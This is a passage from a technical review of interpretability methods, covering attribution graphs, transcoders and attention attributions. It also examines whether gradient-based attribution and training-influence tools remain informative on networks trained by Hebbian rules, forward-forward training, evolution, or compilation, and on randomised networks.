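*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) tested predictions of the effect of replacing one expert with another. Derivative-based predictions worked well when the experimenters fixed the selection of experts in later layers. When those layers could select new experts in response, most of the error remained even with more densely sampled derivatives, but an explicit correction for the new selection reduced it. This suggests that an attribution graph with large error terms would miss similar effects, because it holds those terms constant even where the real layer's output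 would jump.

Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of transformer. *DifFRACT* (2026) trains transcoders for 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1. This supports the view that the method depends more on the additive structure than on the task.

### How much of the computation the graph captures

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with misspellings and random capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the features behind the refusal could not be traced back to their source.

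One measure of this problem is the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit for each node's inputs. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which lets the number of active features vary between layers, improved the replacement score by 0.04 over a per-layer version with the same total number of active features.

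High scores show that features account for the output, but the original network may produce it by different steps. To test this, researchers change a feature's activation, insert the resulting output into the original network and observe the effect. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

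Across 20 prompts, they compared each feature's influence on later features, as calculated from the graph, with the effect of removing that feature from the network, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They caution that direct edges are almost bound to pass such tests, because with attention frozen, inserting a decoder vector changes the next feature's pre-activation by the amount the formula gives. The test is informative because it also checks whether effects continue as predicted over several steps.

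A broader test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original network. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew over later layers and were more severe in the size of the changes than in their direction.

Researchers often have to push features well beyond their normal range to change the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets in the Qwen-3 models, multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and a new rhyme's by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without intervention. The features clearly affect the rhyme, but changes this large are weaker evidence of how much the features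 contribute at normal strength.

The training loss may encourage a transcoder to learn the wrong steps. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts. If the network computes something in two steps, a cross-layer transcoder can often use one feature in the early layer that writes the final result directly to the later layer. This uses fewer active features and can reconstruct every output perfectly, but the graph omits the middle step. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this. Per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, which studied how GPT-2 compares numbers, found interesting structure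 but noted hints that the transcoder might break the mechanism down differently from GPT-2 itself.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the slopes of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. The slopes agreed mainly for features that closely matched a single MLP unit. In the later layers of many models, such features accounted for at least about half of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs and didn't match the MLP's slopes.

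One alternative to transcoders keeps only the most active MLP units and adds a trained linear correction. It reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that a transcoder captures what matters for the model's predictions.

Comparing slopes would be useless for a block made of step functions, because the true slopes are zero. The perturbation tests would still work, since they need only forward runs.

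### Adding attention to the graph

An attribution graph computed with frozen attention patterns doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found that word, which is the interesting part. In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, without explaining how the model recognised the right option.

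Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with what they call QK attributions. Before the scores for different positions compete with each other, an attention score is a product of two vectors, the query and the key. If each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ · W · v_j)

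Here i indexes features at the query position and j indexes features at the key position, a is a feature's activation, v is its vector, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The formula leaves out bias and error terms. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and the bracket equals 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This decomposition, which Ge and colleagues had already used in 2024, requires multiplication but no derivative.

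In the Aunt Sally prompt, important pairs involved features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced these features on the earlier "Sally", but only in the attention computation of certain heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. But the method explains the score for each position separately and doesn't automatically identify which competing positions affected the final pattern.

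Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. With ordinary transcoders, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between features. In a network with ten heads per layer, a signal has eleven options at each layer, which gives about 161,000 routes over five layers, ignoring differences in word position. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer of the residual stream, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They get these features from sparse autoencoders, which are like transcoders but reconstruct the vector they read instead of predicting an MLP's output.

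A sparse autoencoder leaves the MLP in place, so an edge from one layer to the next has to include the MLP's derivative. This version of the attribution graph therefore needs an MLP with a usable derivative, because if the MLP were a block of step functions, its part of every edge would be zero. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that attributions computed this way are no longer linear and may hold only close to the particular prompt.

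They considered two alternatives that keep transcoders. One uses sparse replacements for the attention layers, and the other uses autoencoders on the attention outputs. Both accumulated larger errors across layers.

Other groups have pursued sparse replacements for attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined one, Lorsa, with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and recovered the circuit for repeating an earlier sequence. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built graphs with both components for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs still use transcoders, so they can explain attention without going back to derivatives through the MLPs.

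*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the network instead of the tool, using further training to make most of the network's attention connections inactive. In a version of GPT-2 trained this way, 90% of the attribution for an edge came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. The simpler graph describes the retrained network and may not describe the original.

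## Gradient tools on networks trained without backpropagation

The formulas for integrated gradients, attribution patching and attribution graphs don't depend on how a network got its weights. But nearly all published tests of these tools use networks trained by gradient descent. In a few exceptions, researchers ran gradient-based or related tools on a network trained by a Hebbian rule, on networks whose layers learned separately, and on transformers whose weights came from a compiler.

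### Finding what Hebbian neurons respond to

Journé and colleagues trained their Hebbian network, SoftHebb, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has three hidden convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each layer learned from a single pass through the training images, without labels, and then stayed fixed while the next layer learned. A linear classifier on top of the hidden layers then learned from the labels by gradient descent. The network classified 80.3% of test images correctly, compared with 84.0% for a similar network trained entirely by backpropagation.

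To find what a hidden neuron responds to, they started from a square of random pixels and repeatedly changed it to increase the neuron's total weighted input. They kept the sum of the squared pixel values at 1, because otherwise larger pixel values alone could keep raising the response. Simonyan and colleagues had used a similar method to raise class scores. Each step needs the derivative of this weighted input with respect to the pixels, so the backward pass runs through all the earlier Hebbian layers but not the classifier, the only part trained by gradient descent.

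Journé and colleagues made four checks on the results:

1. The optimisation ran for enough steps to converge.
2. In the first layer, the images it found matched the neurons' weights.
3. Hidden neurons were strongly active when the network received inputs that matched the images found for them.
4. Other starting images led to the same result.

Gradient ascent can be checked on the first layer because the right answer is known. The input of length 1 that most excites a neuron is the neuron's weights divided by their length, so for weights (3, 4) gradient ascent should find (0.6, 0.8). For deeper layers, running the network on the images that gradient ascent found is a useful check, because it needs only a forward pass and would expose a misleading derivative.

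They also compared gradient ascent with a derivative-free method from Miconi's *Hebbian Learning with Gradients* (2021). That method draws a deeper neuron's preferred image by adding up the images for the previous layer's neurons, each multiplied by its connection weight, and leaves out the effects of pooling and activation functions. On SoftHebb, the images from gradient ascent excited the neurons more than the images from Miconi's code.

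The published images for deeper layers come from a four-layer SoftHebb network trained on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, most of them unlabelled. The images become more complex with depth, and include mixtures of edge patterns as well as other shapes and textures. Journé and colleagues acknowledge that individual images are hard to interpret, which they say is common in deep networks. A search for the photograph patches that most excited each neuron also found larger and more complex features in the fourth layer than in the first. This search needs only forward passes.

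These results show that derivatives through a Hebbian network can guide a long optimisation to inputs that the neurons respond to strongly. The experiment covered only hidden neurons, so it didn't test whether derivatives can explain the network's classifications.

### Competition in learning and in the forward computation

SoftHebb's learning rule has a non-differentiable step, which finds the most active neuron and reverses the sign of the weight change for all the others. But this step only affects learning. In the forward computation, each layer subtracts the average activity from every neuron, sets negative results to zero and raises the rest to a power.

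In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, that power is 0.7. The slope of u^0.7 is 0.7 at u = 1 and about 5.6 at u = 0.001, and it grows without limit as u approaches zero from above. The function is still continuous, so the attributions from integrated gradients should add up to the change in output. The steep slopes near zero may require more points in the sum that approximates the integral.

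Miconi's basic network learns by a Hebbian rule, and its filters compete in the forward computation as well as during learning. At each position in the image, the network sets the most active filter's output to 1 and all the others to 0. A small enough change in the pixels almost never changes which filter is most active, so the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. An improved version keeps the Hebbian rule but uses the competition only for learning and passes graded activations to the next layer, which gives it useful gradients.

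### Activation maps for forward-forward networks

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer separately. Every training image has a label built into it, which is correct for half of the images and wrong for the other half. Each layer uses gradient descent to increase the sum of its squared activations on correctly labelled images and reduce it on the others. No derivative passes back from one layer to another.

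In *Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm*, Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used the algorithm to train image classifiers. On the MNIST digits, their best network reached 99.16% test accuracy, about the same as a comparable network trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network reached 68.6%, compared with 85.4% for backpropagation.

To see which parts of an image the networks used, they drew class activation maps. The method requires a linear classifier that reads the activations of the convolutional layers. The map's value for class c at position p is

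M_c(p) = Σ_k w_ckp · A_k(p)

where A_k(p) is the activation of filter k at position p, and w_ckp is the classifier's weight from that activation to the class. Suppose two filters have activations of 2 and 1 at some position, and their weights for the digit 7 are 0.5 and −0.3. The map's value there is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. If the classifier reads only one layer, adding up the values over all positions gives the class score, apart from any constant.

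Class activation maps use weights and activations and need no backward pass. Because the classifier is linear, each of its weights is also the derivative of the class score with respect to one activation. A backward pass through the classifier would therefore give the same map without reaching the convolutional layers. The maps would work just as well if those layers were step functions, so they are not evidence that derivatives through a forward-forward network are useful.

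The maps for MNIST highlighted sensible parts of the digits. For a 2, networks trained by the forward-forward algorithm and by backpropagation used the same three areas but emphasized them differently. For a 7, the second layer of the forward-forward network responded more to the inside of the horizontal line, and the third layer to its edges. Scodellaro and colleagues based these observations on a few example images and did not test them by altering the highlighted areas.

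When the labels were faint wave patterns added to CIFAR-10 photographs, the maps mostly highlighted the image borders, and accuracy was only 60.9%. Scodellaro and colleagues concluded that the network was detecting the wave patterns instead of learning about the objects. Labels that altered the shapes in the photographs led to more localised maps and higher accuracy (68.6%).

The maps apply only to the version of the network with a linear classifier. A forward-forward network can also classify an image by trying every label and choosing the one that produces the largest squared activations. That version has no classifier weights to build a map from.

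### Circuit discovery in compiled transformers

Tracr is a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. Nobody trains the transformer, and because its program is known, researchers can check whether a tool finds the right circuit. One Tracr model reverses a list. Another calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x", so for the input y, x, z, x, w it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

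Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared three methods on these models:

- **Head importance score for pruning (HISP)** multiplies the change in a component's activation by the derivative of the metric, takes the absolute value and averages over inputs. Conmy and colleagues note that this is attribution patching apart from the absolute value.
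- **Subnetwork probing** gives each component an adjustable number that fades its activation between the current and replacement values. It sets these numbers by gradient descent, using derivatives through the network, whose weights stay fixed.
- **ACDC** patches one edge at a time and removes the edge if the effect is small. It uses only forward runs.

The following scores measure how well each method separates the circuit's parts from the rest of the network, with 1 being perfect. Gaps between the circuits a method produced are scored pessimistically, so scores can fall well below the 0.5 normally expected from guessing. The methods replaced activations with values from another input.

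| Method | Fraction, edges | Reversal, edges | Fraction, components | Reversal, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.909 | 0.750 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.818 | 0.375 |
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.312 |

These low scores seem to result more from the choice of replacement activations than from the use of derivatives on compiled networks. ACDC, which takes no derivatives, did no better than HISP on either model, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros instead.

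Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the reason. In the model that calculates fractions, one edge carries only information about word position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with a value from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues included this edge in their answer key because they assumed replacement with zeros, but the methods had been run with values from other inputs.

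HISP and subnetwork probing were also at a disadvantage because they scored components, not edges. Conmy and colleagues had counted an edge as part of the circuit if both of its components scored highly, but an unimportant edge can connect two important components. Miller and colleagues adapted both methods to score edges directly, and matched the answer key to the type of replacement. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

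This is direct but limited evidence that attribution patching can work on a transformer that nobody trained. The models are tiny, and each performs only one task. The fraction model has two layers with one attention head each, and it uses only one of the heads. The test also checks only the ranking of the edges, so the estimated effects could still be too large or too small.

Conmy and colleagues ran another test on a small language model with shuffled weights, which should no longer contain the circuit they were looking for. All three methods did better on the original model. But when the replacement values were zeros, HISP and subnetwork probing still found parts of the shuffled network that improved the test's measure. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist. So a tool can run without errors on an unusual network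 and still give misleading results.

Sparse autoencoders are another way to study compiled networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) applied a method based on them to four Tracr models, including two that sort lists, and identified the attention components in each circuit with a perfect score of 1.0. Like a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder is trained on recorded activations, so its training requires no derivative through the transformer. The result is therefore some evidence that the sparse models behind attribution graphs could be fitted to a network with hand-set weights. Compiled networks are probably an easy case, because the compiler keeps the program's variables separate in the residual stream.

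### Combinations without published results

There seem to be no published examples of the following:

- Integrated gradients on a network trained by a Hebbian rule or by evolution.
- Attribution patching on a network trained by a Hebbian rule or by evolution.
- An attribution graph for a network trained by a Hebbian rule or by evolution.

Researchers have used other methods to study evolved networks, including agents that play Atari games and the image-generating networks of Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures.

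For SoftHebb, two of the missing experiments would be simple. An analyst could run integrated gradients on a class score with a plain baseline image and check whether the attributions add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. The analyst could also test attribution patching by copying one filter's activations from one photograph to another and comparing the measured change in the class score with the estimate. Either experiment would be more informative if repeated on a network of the same design trained by backpropagation, because any difference in the tool's accuracy could then be due to the training rule.

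Building an attribution graph would take more work. SoftHebb has no residual stream, so each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Its pooling operations also keep only the largest activation in each small area, so the analyst would have to record which activations were kept and hold those selections constant, as attribution graphs do with attention patterns.

### What "trained without gradients" leaves out

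Training without backpropagation often still uses gradients, contrary to what the mistaken argument in the first section assumed. The forward-forward algorithm uses gradient descent within each layer, and some Hebbian rules are equivalent to gradient descent on a suitable loss.

For a neuron with output y = w · x, the simplest Hebbian rule changes the weight in proportion to x · y. The loss −y²/2 has the derivative −x · y with respect to w, so gradient descent on this loss produces exactly the Hebbian change. Miconi gives losses for this rule and for two others, which change the weight in proportion to y(x − w) and y(x − yw). Miconi uses losses because Hebbian changes are awkward to program by hand in a convolutional layer, where each weight applies to many overlapping patches of the image. A standard machine-learning library can instead compute the changes from the loss by automatic differentiation.

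For example, the rule y(x − yw) corresponds to gradient descent on the loss (x − yw)²/2, with y treated as a constant. If x = 2, y = 1 and w = 0.5, the derivative of this loss with respect to w is −1.5. Gradient descent therefore increases w by 1.5 times the learning rate, and y(x − yw) is also 1.5.

A training rule's equivalence to gradient descent means less when the loss treats some quantities as constants. Any weight change c results from gradient descent on the loss −c · w if c is treated as a constant, so every training rule would qualify. The claim is stronger if training reduces one fixed loss over time. SoftHebb arguably does this, since Journé and colleagues report an earlier proof that its basic rule reduces the difference between the distribution of the data and the distribution that the network represents. In either case, each layer learns from its own activity and receives no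 derivatives from later layers.

Evolution strategies also approximate gradient descent, by following the gradient of the average score over many randomly perturbed copies of a network. This gradient approaches the ordinary derivative as the perturbations shrink. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its score is w³. At w = 1, the ordinary derivative is 3. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, evolution strategies give 3 + 3σ² on average, which is 6 for σ = 1 and 3.03 for σ = 0.1.

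Sarkar and colleagues proved that, as the number of weights d increases, the average update converges to the ordinary derivative if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The square root appears because changing d weights by random amounts of size σ moves the network a total distance of about σ√d. With a million weights and σ = 0.001, the distance is about 1. The condition makes this distance shrink towards zero, so the perturbed networks stay in a region where the score changes almost linearly. If the noise doesn't shrink fast enough, the update either retains some effect of the curvature or diverges.

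The proof covers a broad class of scores, including some that contain jumps. It concerns the average over all possible perturbations, but a training run can test only some of them, so it also has sampling error. If the score is flat around the current weights, the ordinary derivative is zero and provides no guidance. Evolving a network made of steps, such as the integer-only language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained, therefore presumably depends on perturbations large enough to cross the steps.

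"Trained without backpropagation" describes all these networks more accurately than "trained without gradients". The latter does fit networks trained by genetic algorithms, which only select and mutate, and compiled networks, which aren't trained at all.

### Methods that ask about training

Some explanation methods depend on how a network was trained, because they estimate which training examples were responsible for an output. Two of the best known, TracIn and influence functions, differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, as gradient descent does.

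Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan introduced TracIn in 2020, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The method starts from what happens in one training step. When gradient descent trains on example z, it changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example. To first order, this reduces the loss on a test example z′ by η∇L(z) · ∇L(z′). Adding up these reductions over the whole of training would give the total effect of z, but would require the weights at every step. The practical version uses a limited number of saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

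TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i ∇L(w_i, z) · ∇L(w_i, z′)

where w_i is the weights at checkpoint i. A positive result means that training on z helped with z′, and a negative result means that it hurt.

The small ReLU network from the first section illustrates one term of the sum. With w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, the training example x = 1 with target 5 has the gradient (3, 2). For a test example with x = 2 and target 10, the output is 12 and the gradient is (12, 8). The dot product is 3 × 12 + 2 × 8 = 52, so with a learning rate of 0.01 TracIn predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.52. The training step changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98, and the test loss actually falls by 0.48.

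TracIn's formula assumes that each training step follows the gradient of the loss. If a Hebbian rule produced the weights, the formula would describe steps that never took place. The formula is only approximate even for gradient-based optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient.

TracIn's reasoning can be adapted to other training rules if someone records the actual weight changes. To first order, a weight change Δw changes the test loss by ∇L(z′) · Δw, whatever caused the change. If a Hebbian step on some image changed the two weights above by 0.05 and −0.02, the test loss would rise by about 12 × 0.05 − 8 × 0.02 = 0.44. This works even if the training rule doesn't use derivatives, as long as the test loss is differentiable in the weights.

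SoftHebb's hidden layers learn before the classifier exists, so there is no classification loss to differentiate during that period. The analyst would have to use the finished classifier or choose a different loss. For evolution strategies, the analyst can divide each update among the training examples if the score is an average over them. A genetic algorithm is harder to analyse because it keeps or discards whole networks, so there may be no separate weight change for each example.

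Influence functions come from statistics. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimate how the best weights would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Let w\* be weights that minimise the average loss over the training set, and let H be the matrix of that average loss's second derivatives at w\*. If the loss on example z receives a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves by approximately −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). The effect on the loss for a test example z′ is approximately

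−ε ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For a training set of n examples, removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Suppose a model has one weight w and the loss on each example is (w − z)²/2. For the training examples 1, 2 and 6, the best weight is their mean, 3. The second derivative is 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Setting ε to −1/3 gives a predicted change of −1, so the estimated best weight without that example is 2. The true value is 1.5. The estimate is poor because removing one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be within about 0.1% of the true one.

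This calculation uses the finished weights and the loss, not the training steps, so influence functions still work under a different training rule if the loss has second derivatives with respect to the weights and the weights are near a minimum of that loss. A network trained by evolution strategies could meet both conditions. Ordinary deep networks often don't meet the method's assumptions exactly, because training stops before reaching a minimum or because H has no inverse. Analysts often add a small constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible.

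SoftHebb only partly meets the conditions for influence functions. Its linear classifier is fitted by gradient descent on a smooth loss, so influence functions can estimate how a labelled image affected the classifier, with the hidden layers held fixed. They can't estimate how that image affected the hidden layers, because the Hebbian rule did not minimise the classification loss. Extending them to those layers would require a loss that the Hebbian rule does minimise and evidence that one pass through the images brought the weights close to its minimum.

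No training example contributed to the weights of a compiled transformer, so there is no training influence to measure. An analyst could still choose a dataset and calculate influence functions on it, but the result would describe a hypothetical retraining of the network.

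## Whether a derivative that exists is informative

Automatic differentiation returns a derivative for every pixel even when a network's weights are random numbers. The derivative correctly describes the random function, but the network has learned nothing to explain. A gradient-based tool can therefore run without errors and still produce a useless explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by comparing a method's maps for a trained network with its maps for a copy with random weights. If the maps are much the same, they can't depend much on what the network learned.

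### Maps of randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced Inception's weights with random values in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recomputed the maps after each step.

Plain derivative maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random.

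The integrated gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird after several randomization steps, but the signs of the attributions had become unreliable. The rank correlation between the original and new attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the correlation between their absolute values stayed higher.

The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline. For example, a linear network might receive the four-pixel input (0, 0, 1, 1), with a black baseline and the object in the last two pixels.

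| | Weights | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Random | −0.7, 0.1, −0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0, −0.6, 0.3 | −0.3 |

Both maps are zero on the background and non-zero on the object. Both also satisfy completeness, because the attributions in each map sum to the change in that network's output. Completeness shows that the attributions account for the function, whether or not the function is worth explaining.

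In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Plain derivatives again differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of the digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

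Even plain derivatives of an untrained network can trace the outlines of objects in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one random filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and sums them. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, but near an edge some switch on or off, which changes the derivative.

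For example, suppose each unit computes 2 × (left pixel) − (centre pixel) − 0.5 × (right pixel), and a long row of pixels changes from 0.2 to 1. Every unit is active except the two at the boundary. Far from the boundary, each pixel's derivative is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The four pixels around the boundary have derivatives of −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 1. A saliency map would highlight the edge, although the weights have nothing to do with any task.

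The results of such tests depend on the images as well as the method. If a picture contains a single object, maps from very different networks may all highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain derivatives both passed this version of the test, so the failure of guided backpropagation in the original test does not prove that its maps never depend on the network.

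Randomisation is still an easy control to run on a network trained in an unusual way. The analyst randomises the weights in a copy of the network and runs the tool again. If the results barely change, then however the network was trained, the original explanation has little to do with that training.

### Classifier training leaves the derivatives open

A network trained by gradient descent has learned something, but its derivatives may still be uninformative. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a short argument for this. A classifier converts its logits f_1, f_2, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

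p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. This holds even if the number varies with the input, so for any function g(x), a network with logits f_i(x) + g(x) gives the same probabilities as one with logits f_i(x).

Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits 2x1 and 0. Only x1 affects the probabilities. Adding 5x2 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but the first logit then has a derivative of 2 with respect to x1 and 5 with respect to x2. A saliency map of this logit would mark x2 as the more important input, although x2 has no effect on the classification.

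The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is equal for the two networks on every example and gives gradient descent no basis for selecting one over the other. The networks don't violate implementation invariance, because they compute different logits, but training does not determine which logits the analyst will find.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After a deliberate alteration of this kind, heatmaps computed from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

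An analyst can avoid this problem by differentiating a probability or the difference between two logits, because g cancels in both. Nanda uses a logit difference for attribution patching. Integrated gradients does not avoid the problem if applied to a single logit. In the example, it would attribute 5 times the change in x2 to x2, and the attributions would still add up to the change in the logit.

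The derivative of the loss can also change greatly when the loss itself barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, rapid wave, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but the derivative by up to 10. For a single input x, integrated gradients largely removes the wave, because its rises and falls cancel along the path and change the attribution by at most 0.002. But the sum that approximates the integral needs enough points to follow the wave.

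It is puzzling that derivatives usually look sensible in ordinary classifiers if they can be so arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class's logit can also serve as a rough estimate of how likely an image is among real images of that class, in which case its derivative points towards more typical images. They trained four copies of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with different terms added to the loss. Score matching is meant to bring the estimate closer to the real distribution of images, and anti-score matching does the reverse. A third term penalised large derivatives of the logit with respect to the input.

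They then generated images by gradient ascent on the class scores and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Term added to the loss | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on input derivatives | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested the derivatives by deleting pixels. They replaced the pixels that had the smallest derivatives with the image's average value and measured how well the network still classified the result. The networks trained with score matching or the derivative penalty did best, and the one trained with anti-score matching did worst. The top two could have done better partly because they tolerate damaged images better. To rule that out, Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's derivatives to choose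 which pixels to delete, but tested all the damaged images on the ordinary network. Derivatives from the top two networks identified the pixels it could do without more accurately than its own derivatives did.

All four networks had the same architecture and learned by gradient descent. The network with the least useful derivatives was more accurate than the one trained with score matching. So neither gradient training nor high accuracy guarantees that a derivative will be informative.

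### Whether gradient training favours smooth networks

Gradient training could still make informative derivatives more likely. Gradient descent takes many small steps, each based on a linear approximation, so it may tend to find functions that linear approximations describe well. Evolution and Hebbian rules may lack this tendency. Gradient-based tools would then run on networks trained in those ways but give worse estimates, so their good results on ordinary networks would not carry over. This objection is more serious than the mistaken argument in the first section because it concerns the tools' accuracy, not whether they can run.

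Srinivas and Fleuret offer some support for it by suggesting that ordinary gradient descent may contain a hidden penalty on large derivatives, similar to one that Barrett and Dherin described in 2020. But Barrett and Dherin's penalty applies to derivatives with respect to the weights, and attribution tools need well-behaved derivatives with respect to inputs and activations.

The objection also conflates two kinds of smoothness. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) cites work connecting stable attributions with Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and so limits the size of the slope. Attribution patching's errors come from changes in the slope. For example, the slope of sin(h) never exceeds 1, but attribution patching estimates an effect of 3.14 for a move from 0 to π, when the true effect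 is 0.

Evolution strategies score perturbed networks, so they tend to avoid weight settings where a small perturbation would ruin the score. This favours functions that are smooth in the weights, but whether it also makes them smooth in the inputs is as uncertain as it is for gradient descent.

Architecture also affects derivatives. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) added a fixed rule for how units respond to their neighbours' activity, and trained networks with and without it by backpropagation. They report that, with the rule, saliency maps shifted from the background to the object. This is a single independent preprint, and the randomised networks above show that an architecture can produce plausible maps without any learning. Still, the result illustrates that the training rule is only one of several things that shape a derivative.

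### Evolved networks that play Atari games

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compares networks trained by seven algorithms to play Atari games. Five use gradient descent. Of these, A2C and IMPALA learn directly which action to take, while DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn how much reward to expect from each action. The other two algorithms are an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm. All the networks process the last four frames through three convolutional layers of the same design, but their later layers differ somewhat.

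The first-layer filters in the gradient-trained networks sometimes resembled edge detectors. The evolved networks had less regular filters, even where they achieved competitive scores. The gradient-trained networks also put more weight on the current frame than on earlier ones, which the evolved networks did not. But gradient descent didn't always produce regular filters. In the game Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn, their filters also looked more random.

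Such and colleagues also watched videos of the networks' activations during play. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, they noticed a neuron in an Ape-X network that tracked the submarine's position. They confirmed this by finding the patches of the screen that activated it most. They found no such specialised neuron in the evolved networks, whose activity seemed to be spread over more units.

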